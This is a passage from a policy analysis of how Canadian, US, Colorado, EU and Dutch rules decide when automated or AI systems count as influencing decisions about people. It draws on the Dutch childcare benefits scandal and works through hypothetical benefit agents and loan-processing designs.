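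The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must reconsider each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them. Canada, by contrast, applies its directive to any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Canada's rule is better for the people in the pilot, because they face an untested system and can lose a benefit as easily as anyone else.

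The chief AI officer can waive a system's safeguards but must also promote AI within the agency, and so has reasons to want the system running. Canada has a similar conflict, because the official responsible for the program is also responsible for the assessment that sets its level.

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The number of high-impact uses in an inventory is a poor measure of risk. An agency may report few because its tools are harmless, or because it reads "principal basis" narrowly. Two agencies could use the same software on similar claims and classify it differently, because each agency's chief AI officer sets up its process for deciding. The published explanations are more useful than the totals because outsiders can compare the reasons.

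### Which mistakes cost more

The two designs treat the same benefits office quite differently.

| What the office does | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads an AI summary of a claim along with the full file | In scope, with duties that depend on the level | High-impact only if the summary is a principal basis |
| AI recommends refusals, and officers nearly always agree | In scope, with duties that depend on the level | Probably high-impact, so all seven practices apply |
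| Software refuses claims using fixed rules that officials devised | In scope, with duties that depend on the level | Not AI under the memorandum |
| AI helps decide 500 real claims in a short pilot | In scope, with duties that depend on the level | Exempt from the seven practices if certified |

A mistake about influence matters much less in Canada than in the United States. If a Canadian department wrongly thinks its officers ignore a summary, the directive still applies, and the department must at least publish an assessment, test for bias and explain how to appeal. A US agency that makes the same mistake can skip all seven practices. Mistakes about seriousness can still have serious consequences in Canada, since a few points may decide whether a person has to make the final decision.

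The Canadian approach requires a lot of paperwork even for minor systems. The Employment Insurance assessment runs to 20 pages for a system at the lowest level, and a department with dozens of minor tools may fill in the forms carelessly or not at all. The World Privacy Forum (2024) also warns that scores like these can create new risks if people make errors or misread them. The US approach lets an agency focus on fewer systems, and OMB wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk, so the seven practices need not be equally demanding for every system.

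That saving is worthwhile only if agencies pick the right systems, and they have to pick them at the start, when they know least about how much their staff will rely on the output. A Canadian department can put off the question of reliance because it needs to know only that the system assists a decision and how a wrong decision would affect the person.

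## When the system routes cases or carries out the work

Most influence tests are designed for software that advises a person, who then decides. Software that routes cases or carries out the work does not fit this pattern. It can cause someone to lose a benefit by selecting them for a close check or a long wait, or by closing their file, without recommending a refusal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

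The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake in an application can leave a family with a large debt. The tax authority said it wanted to catch mistakes early and spare families those repayments.

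From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" for this purpose. The model was trained on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Each month, officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. The tax authority also gave a slightly different account, in which officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, and then some of the highest-scoring ones below that.

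The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. While they checked an application, the tax authority could hold back the payment and ask the parents for evidence. If the officials approved the application, the parents got the withheld money later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) states more bluntly that selection immediately suspended payments.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though not enough to produce a high score by itself. The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Nationality is relevant to the benefit, because foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in the model was unlawful because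 it was unnecessary, and that it was also discriminatory.

Amnesty called it racial profiling. The government replied that considering whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because a model that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else separates people by nationality.

Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that people of foreign descent had 8.39 times the odds of being selected by the model in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. These figures do not isolate the effect of the nationality indicator, because other indicators may also have been more common among people of foreign descent.

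The data protection authority set out to examine Article 22 among other rules, but the violations it found were of the general duties to process personal data lawfully and fairly, which apply whether a person or a system makes the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing. A case under Article 22 would have been harder to make, because an official reviewed the applications that the model selected.

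### How much of the harm came from the model

The model can explain only part of the scandal. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and 42,000 people had come forward as victims by 2021. A hundred applications a month comes to about 7,200 from 2013 to 2018. Even if all of them had led to false accusations, most of the victims would have got into trouble some other way. The tax authority's other account of the selection could raise the 7,200 figure, but Amnesty calls the model a small, though important, part of the affair.

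Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud. Families could have to repay all their benefits over a missing signature. If officials labelled parents as fraudsters and demanded more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed by default that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

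The model was dangerous largely because of these policies. If two families made the same small mistake, the one with the higher score faced an investigation that could bankrupt it, while the other kept its money. Someone assessing the model alone could have concluded that it only chose files for a person to check.

### Student grants and the call for a halt

A second Dutch system lasted longer, from 2012 to 2023. The student finance agency DUO used risk profiling to choose which students to investigate for abuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection*, a November 2024 briefing, found that the system discriminated by race and socioeconomic status.

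In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body, urged the government to suspend data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place. The commission said people often do not know that the government is profiling them or what criteria it uses, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). People who do not know they were profiled can contest a demand for repayment but have no reason to contest the selection that led to it. The commission accepted that a halt would seriously affect government agencies. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that the commission's final report nevertheless called for an end to profiling like DUO's.

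In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), a member of the commission argues that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works, and that random checks are at least as effective. The second claim is probably too general. If most errors come from a few recognisable kinds of application, a good model should find more of them per hour of work than random checks would. But an agency needs some random checks to find out whether its model is that good, because checking only the cases the model selects can't show how many errors it missed.

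### When selection counts as a decision

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) explains how Article 22 applies to routing. The finance ministry had asked about income tax returns. Software applies selection rules to every return, and if no rule flags it, the software also issues the tax assessment. Officials handle the flagged returns. The advice treats the choice between these routes as a "decision" because, in its reading, any choice by a system counts as one if it has consequences for an individual. Whether Article 22 applies depends mostly on how serious those consequences are.

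An ordinary check usually doesn't affect someone significantly, even if they have to answer questions and wait longer for an assessment. A higher chance that an official will find a genuine mistake usually doesn't either. This seems right, since nobody has a strong claim to keep money they received through an undetected error. But selection can affect someone significantly if it leads automatically to an unannounced home visit, if the agency shares the result with other bodies, or if it keeps happening. For example, software might select a taxpayer because first-time homeowners often make mistakes. Spending one evening finding documents is a minor burden, but a full check every year because of that first selection may not be.

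Human review has to come before the consequences, as with other decisions under Article 22. Under the advice, the official must also know how the selection rule works. The officials in the childcare affair could not see why the model had chosen a case, so their review would probably fail this standard. Selected applications also did not go through automatically, so the delay began before the officials had looked at the file.

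The authority was writing about tax returns, but its reasoning would also apply to AI agents. An agent that closes an application makes a choice with consequences, even if the organisation calls this housekeeping. The authority also considers combined effects, which matters if an agent imposes several small burdens on the same person. Its 2026 decision against Uber, which covered even temporary account suspensions, was consistent with this approach.

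The advice has not settled whether the tax authority's systems are lawful. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses a news report that more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms were illegal. The authority considered this exaggerated because the regulator had only questioned whether they complied.

### Ten small steps

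Suppose a city lets an AI agent prepare housing benefit claims. The agent checks the form, asks for missing documents, reads the replies, sends reminders and closes the file if nothing usable arrives in time. An official decides every complete claim. One claimant's landlord has misspelled her name on the lease, so the agent asks for proof that she has changed her name. She hasn't changed it, so she has no proof to send. Three weeks later she gets a letter saying that her file is closed, although the official never saw her claim.

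Suppose the agent takes ten steps on each claim, and each step changes the outcome of 2% of claims. If the steps are independent, no step changes the outcome for 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, of claims. At least one step changes the outcome for the other 18.3%.

| Number of steps | Share of cases affected | Cases affected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 961 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1,829 |
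| 20 | 33.2% | 3,324 |

An office that examined each step separately would find ten effects of 2% and might call all of them trivial.

The calculation assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. It also assumes that difficulty at one step does not make difficulty at the next more likely, which is doubtful because people who read the language poorly or have no scanner may struggle at every step. If the same 2% of claimants had trouble each time, the total would still be 2%, but fixing one step would not help them because the other nine would still stop them. If no claimant had trouble twice, the total would be 20%. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and the city has to follow cases to the end to find out.

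### What the texts in Colorado and the EU would count

Colorado's act focuses on influence, but its wording could also cover actions taken by agents. The act defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action", so closing a file could qualify even without a formal refusal. Sending an application to a fraud team could also meet the act's test of material influence, because it alters how the decision is made.

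The exclusions make this less certain. The exclusion for administrative routing, workflow management and communicating decisions does not apply if the system has material influence. Another exclusion has no such condition, but it covers only tools that people use solely to route or present information, so it does not cover an agent that also closes files. It might still cover software that only sorts a queue, even if people at the back wait two months for a decision.

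The presumption of influence in the Colorado Department of Law's August drafts would help an applicant whose file the software filtered out. It would be less helpful to an applicant whose complete file went to a stricter reviewer, unless that reviewer also saw a score or classification.

The act's exclusion for fraud prevention could leave an insurer with fewer duties toward customers it suspects of fraud than toward those it suspects of mistakes. The Dutch tax authority said its model looked for inaccurate applications, and did not itself use the term "fraud monitoring". If a Colorado insurer used a similar model to choose which claims to investigate, it could try to rely on the exclusion by saying the model detected fraud. It would have a weaker case if it said the model detected mistakes.

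The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act address split-up systems more directly. Paragraph 75 treats several connected AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences an individual decision. The paragraph applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Software that only returns incomplete forms may qualify for the exception for limited tasks, but it would lose that exception as part of the housing benefit agent. The provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by describing the agent as ten harmless components.

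Two other paragraphs are harder to reconcile. Paragraph 76 keeps the exception available for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case. Paragraph 90 seems to deny it to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the joint output influences anything. A component that only detects duplicate documents could be exempt under paragraph 76 but high-risk under paragraph 90. It is better to read paragraph 90 narrowly, because otherwise the classification of a harmless component would depend on whether somebody calls the larger system agentic.

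Even the whole-system approach depends on what the provider intended. If a city connects general-purpose tools from five vendors, those vendors may not have intended to supply a benefits system. The city might then become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. These questions don't arise under US bank guidance, which excludes agentic AI.

Annex III of the AI Act also lists some kinds of routing as high-risk uses, including systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. A patient can die while waiting for an ambulance, so nobody needs to identify a later decision that the software influenced. Legislators could list other queues in which delay is the main harm, but they would have to think of each one.

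### How people supervise the work

An organisation can require a person to approve every action. If the housing benefit agent takes ten steps on each of 10,000 claims, the 100,000 approvals would take about 278 hours at ten seconds each. The organisation could staff this. However, ten seconds is long enough to check the name on a letter but too short to judge whether the agent should have asked for the document. Each approval also covers only one step, so the reviewer may not notice that the claimant has already received four requests. The reported speed of Cigna's claim rejections shows that such approval can become a formality.

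In the Dutch tax process, officials handle only the exceptions. This is fairly safe for taxpayers whose returns the software does not select, because the assessment generally follows the figures they submitted. The same arrangement would be much riskier for claimants whose cases the housing benefit agent handles. If officials saw only the cases the agent flagged as unusual, they might never see a claim it had wrongly closed as incomplete. Whether ordinary cases can safely be left to software depends on what happens to the person concerned when no official intervenes.

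As a safeguard, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises that government software should also look for signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage, such as claiming too little. The childcare model could have served families better if it had checked for underpayments as thoroughly as for overpayments.

Random sampling doesn't rely on the software to identify its own mistakes. If the city examined a random 500 of its 10,000 cases from start to finish, including closed and abandoned ones, it would expect to find about 91 that the agent had affected. It could then estimate the overall rate at roughly 15% to 22%, which is precise enough to show that something was wrong. But more than 1,700 affected claimants would be outside the sample, and the city would still have to find them.

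### Tests, logs and limits on action

A better test would cover the whole workflow. The city could randomly send some claims through its ordinary process and the rest through the agent, then compare how many people got the benefit and how long they waited. It would have to count abandoned claims as well as refusals, because an agent that makes people give up could otherwise appear to lower the refusal rate. This measures the combined effect without anyone having to decide which step was the decision. The main weakness is that an agent can change afterward, so the city would have to repeat the test after significant updates.

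Amnesty International wants compulsory human rights assessments at every stage from design to evaluation. Comparing complete cases would give those assessments evidence of how the system affects people. The comparison would have to include the policies around the system, because the childcare model did much more harm when combined with the tax authority's repayment rules.

Logs would make mistakes easier to trace. The tax authority had not documented the training of its model before March 2016, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm for itself that the model had used nationality since 2013. It also could not establish whether officials had run monthly searches by nationality, because an employee had deleted the searches, citing data protection rules.

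Colorado's required compliance records may include software versions and changelogs, but the act does not expressly require a log of each action. For the closed housing benefit claim, a useful log would record what the agent asked for, what the claimant replied and why the agent rejected the reply. Even a complete log could not replace the comparison, because it would not show whether an official would also have closed the file.

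Some actions need a limit beforehand because a later correction cannot undo the harm. Dutch administrative law lets agencies make many decisions about payments without first hearing the person, if a successful objection can fully reverse the effects. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that automated systems must detect cases where an objection could not do this and give the person a chance to respond before the decision. One sign is an unexpected bill that is large for the person's income and due soon. Such a limit might have protected some of the parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once and suffered losses that compensation years later could not fully restore.

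Whether an action is reversible can depend on the person it affects. A two-month delay in a €400 payment may merely annoy one claimant but get another evicted. Software can distinguish these cases only if it has detailed data on claimants' finances, so this safeguard may require the agency to collect more personal data. Requiring a person to approve every suspension or closure would be simpler, but it would bring back the problem of hurried approvals.

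A law could also base duties on a system's authority to act. The duties would apply if an agent had permission to suspend a payment, close a file or send a refusal without a person's approval, however often it used that permission. An agency could check these permissions in the system's settings before the first case, but it cannot check influence that early. The OCC's November framework for bank examiners includes a similar factor, how much power to act a bank transfers to a system.

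But a trigger limited to final actions would have missed the childcare model, which had no power to refuse anyone. To cover that model, the trigger would have to include the power to delay a payment or choose who is investigated. It would then cover both routing and execution, but also much more software.

### Whether this would cover ordinary automation

Online forms reject entries without a date of birth, and offices have long used simple programs to send reminders and close inactive applications. A legal trigger based on a system's authority to act could cover all of these. The Dutch data protection authority itself calls automated decision-making indispensable for public bodies. If every reminder required an impact assessment and carried a right to human review, agencies would have less time for cases where people need help.

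Dutch law already makes a distinction, based on profiling, that would exempt many simple programs. Public bodies may automate decisions that do not rely on profiling, such as changing a student's grant when a parent's income changes, without a specific law for each agency. A person adds little to the grant decision because the law determines the result once the income is known. Article 22 still requires safeguards for these automated decisions.

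This distinction would have missed part of the childcare affair. The €3,000 threshold was a fixed rule that predicted nothing. Parents above it were treated as culpable without any check and could not repay in instalments. A simple program could apply such a rule to thousands of people, and an exemption for ordinary automation would cover that program.

It makes more sense to limit the duties by the action's effect on the person. Sending a reminder would require little more than a log entry, while closing the file of someone who did not answer would require a warning and a way to reopen it. The test of the whole workflow would still include the reminder, because a confusing one could be why the claimant did not answer. Some old and very simple programs would have to comply, including one that closes every application after 60 days without a reply, because the claimant loses the same benefit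 whether an AI agent or a twenty-year-old script closes her file.

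## One loan process judged under every test

A bank can add software to the same loan process in several ways, and a small design choice can change which laws apply. Suppose a US bank with $50 billion in assets makes consumer loans in California, Colorado and Germany. It is considering five designs:

- Design A: a language model summarises each application. An officer reads the summary, skims the file and decides.
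- Design B: a credit agency supplies a score from 0 to 100. An officer looks at the score, studies the applicant's income and debts, and decides without a fixed cutoff.
- Design C: the bank's own statistical model recommends refusals. An officer signs them without opening the files.
- Design D: a statistical model predicts repayment and sorts files into two queues. An officer approves the quick queue in bulk, and the other queue gets a full review that takes three weeks.
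- Design E: an AI agent asks for documents, closes files that stay incomplete and sends out the results. An officer decides every complete application.

### Exemptions

California's test will rarely matter to this bank. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that a lender collects under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and it largely exempts the use of credit reports too. An ordinary consumer loan application contains little else. The test could matter more for business loans, because the federal act covers only personal and household finance.

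Colorado's act has no general exemption for banks, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it has no minimum company size either. It also covers data sets that California's ADMT rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). A bank must send a second refusal notice unless the one required by federal credit law also meets Colorado's requirements. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan.

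Article 22 does not exempt banks, and the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. But if design D sorted files by suspected fraud instead of expected repayment, it could fall outside both Colorado's act and the AI Act's entry on credit scoring. The US bank guidance excludes generative and agentic systems, so it does not cover designs A and E, regardless of how much of the bank's business depends on them.

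### Results for the five designs

The table shows results as if California's exemption did not apply and every law were in force. Colorado's adopted rules share a column with Standard 2 because they mostly follow it.

| Design | GDPR Article 22 | California, if no exemption applied | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 and adopted rules | High-risk under the EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
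|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: summary | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| B: score | Bank: no. Agency: disputed | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| C: recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: queues | Quick approvals: yes. Full review: usually not | Quick approvals: yes. Full review: no | Quick approvals: yes. Full review: disputed | Quick approvals: yes. Full review: probably not | Yes | Yes |
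| E: agent | Closed files: probably | Closed files: probably | Closed files: probably | Closed files: probably | Disputed | No |

### Summaries and scores

Whether design A is exempt depends largely on what its summary contains. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that a person uses solely to summarise or present information "for human review of administrative processing", but a loan decision may not be administrative processing. A second exclusion covers summaries only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. That condition would have almost no effect if the first exclusion covered every summary. A summary that describes an applicant's income as unreliable is therefore less likely to be exempt than one that lists her payslips.

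The EU AI Act's rule on profiling makes a similar distinction. A tool that only extracts figures could qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks, but one that describes how dependable an applicant seems is evaluating a person and cannot use it. A language model can do both in one paragraph, and its provider has to classify it before seeing what it writes about real applicants.

The answers for Article 22 and California depend on officers continuing to look at the files. If officers start deciding from the summary alone, they no longer consider the other relevant information, and both tests could apply.

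In design B, the officer's work keeps the bank's own decision outside Article 22. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's score can still be a decision itself if the bank draws strongly on it. The agency could argue that the officers would have made nearly all the same decisions without the score. But refusals would still be concentrated among applicants with low scores, and a court might conclude from this pattern that the score was decisive.

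Colorado's two draft standards lead to different results for design B. Under Standard 1, the bank would struggle to call the score trivial, because its officers look at it before every decision. Under Standard 2, the bank could cite the officers' study of income and debts. Under the adopted rules, it would also have to show that the officers had enough time for that study.

AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, thought Standard 2 better reflected how lenders decide, but objected that the standard's list of evidence assumes a person analyses each case. In high-volume lending, it says, the independent factor is often a fixed rule, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score. This is a good point about bankruptcy, which is a fact about the applicant regardless of the software's output, but a minimum score is not an independent factor if the software produced the score.

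### Signatures, queues and closed files

Design C is the easiest case. An officer who signs without opening the file has no actual influence on the refusal, does not meet California's conditions for human involvement, and gives the bank no independent review to cite in Colorado. The Colorado applicant could ask for a human review, although PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules let companies decline such requests in some circumstances.

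In design D, Article 22 covers the quick approvals because nobody assesses them, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions to make these loans. Selection for full review usually falls outside the article because the Dutch data protection authority does not normally treat an ordinary check as a significant effect. However, a three-week wait for the review could be significant for someone who needs the loan to repair the car they drive to work.

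The Colorado result for full review is more contested. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the state to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. The act's exclusion for tools that only route information gives this position some support. But the model in design D also predicts repayment, so it does more than route information. It changes the outcome for anyone the quick queue would have approved but the full review refuses. Under Standard 1, that effect is hard to dismiss as trivial. Under Standard 2, the bank could cite the review as evidence of independent judgment.

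In design E, the bank could argue that it didn't refuse anyone, because the applicants never finished applying. Under Article 22, closing a file would have to affect the applicant significantly, which may depend on how easily she can reopen it. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of a loan, and the bank could argue that closing a file is neither. That argument is weaker in Colorado, where an "action" relating to someone's access to a loan is enough. Colorado's act excludes the routine communication of decisions, so the agent would not come under the act merely by sending out an officer's refusal.

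Under the EU AI Act, the result for design E depends on whether the agent's purpose is on the high-risk list. Its provider could argue that checking for missing payslips does not evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. The European Commission's draft would treat the agent and a connected scoring system as one system if their joint output influenced the decision. Design E has no scoring system, so the provider has a reasonable argument, even though the agent can end an application.

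### Assumed influence and the cost of mistakes

To compare coverage with harm, suppose each design handles 10,000 applications. All the percentages and costs below are assumptions, and half of the changed outcomes are assumed to be mistakes. Mistakes cost less in designs D and E because some applicants can quickly borrow elsewhere or apply again.

| Design | Assumed influence | Changed outcomes | Mistakes | Assumed cost to the applicant of each mistake | Total cost |
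|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: summary | 6% | 600 | 300 | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| B: score | 1% | 100 | 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| C: recommendation | 12% | 1,200 | 600 | $2,000 | $1,200,000 |
| D: queues | 4% | 400 | 200 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| E: agent | 8% | 800 | 400 | $1,000 | $400,000 |

On these figures, the law matches the risk well for design C, which does the most harm and meets every test, but much less well for designs A and B. The summary does six times as much harm as the score, perhaps because it sometimes omits a second income, but it could meet none of the tests in the table. The score is high-risk under the AI Act, comes under the bank guidance and meets Colorado's Standard 1, although it changes only one decision in a hundred.

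If both designs have the same error rate and each mistake does the same harm, design A does more harm than design B whenever it changes more than 1% of decisions. The summary's influence therefore doesn't need to be as high as 6% for the comparison to hold.

The bank still has a reason to test the score in design B and monitor how officers use it, because officers may become less careful when they have twice as many files.

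In design D, most of the harm probably falls on people in the full-review queue, where coverage is weakest. Article 22 most clearly protects people whose loans the bank approves quickly. The rules that protect applicants cover design E better, but the bank guidance excludes it.

The ranking also depends heavily on the share of changes that are mistakes. If only a tenth of design C's changes were mistakes, it would make 120 mistakes and cost applicants $240,000, much less than design A would. None of the tests in the table measures that share before determining whether a system is covered, though a bank that validates its model may learn part of it.

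### A parallel case in a hospital

The FDA's test can treat two products differently even when they have the same influence. Suppose software ranks blood pressure drugs for patients who do not need urgent treatment. One version shows the doctor the guidelines and patient data behind the ranking, while the other shows only the ranking. Only the first can fall outside the device rules, even if both change the same share of prescriptions and make the same mistakes.

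Colorado's act would add little for the patient in either case. It exempts medical devices under FDA oversight and most hospital decisions, even if the software is not a device. The hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies". But if it uses covered software to decide who qualifies for financial help with a bill, it must also describe the software's role and explain how to request a correction. Patients can therefore learn more about the software's role in a refusal of financial help than in a prescription.

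### Who classifies, when and on what evidence

In all of these regimes, an organisation with a stake in the result is the first to classify the system. The regimes differ more in when it does so and in what others can check.

| Test | Who classifies first | When | Who has to prove what | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The lender, or the agency for its score | Before use, though the answer depends on each review | Courts differ: Uber had to show real human review, but Munich requires claimants to prove reliance on a score | The speed of a refusal; an explanation if the article applies |
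| California | The business | Before use | No presumption helps the regulator | A notice, if the business gives one |
| Colorado | The deployer | Before use, though the answer can differ between applicants | The deployer must rebut the presumption | A public notice and an explanation after a refusal, if the act applies |
| EU AI Act | The provider | Before sale | The provider must document why an exception applies | An entry in the EU database, with some sections restricted |
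| US bank guidance | The bank | Usually before use, and again as use grows | No enforceable burden | Almost nothing, though examiners can ask for records |
| FDA guidance | The developer | Before sale | The developer must be able to support its classification | The labelling and what the clinician sees |

An early classification lets an organisation test a system before it harms anyone. The Federal Reserve and the other bank agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, although an urgent business need may justify using the model before validation. But the documents for design C might describe an officer who makes the final decision, when only later records would show that she signs 500 refusals an hour.

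The burden of proof may matter more to a refused applicant than the definition of influence. In design B, an applicant suing the agency in Munich would have to prove how the bank used her score, whereas in Colorado the bank would have to produce evidence of its officer's review. The German case is therefore harder to prove, but the applicant can bring it herself. In Colorado, only the attorney general can bring the case.

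Colorado's October draft would also have given outsiders some useful evidence. According to Crenshaw, it treated a final score as personal data that the business must hand over on request. He objected that people could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. They could also use them to study the bank's decisions. If 300 refused applicants shared their scores and none had scored above 39, that would suggest the bank approves almost everyone who scores 40 or more. The scores would not show whether anyone below 40 got a loan, because the group would include no approved applicants.

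Design A gives outsiders the least to examine, because it produces no score they could request and a refusal letter will not mention a fact that the summary left out. An investigator could find the omission by comparing the summary with the file, if the bank had kept both. If Colorado's act does not cover the tool, the bank may be free to delete the summary as soon as the officer has read it.
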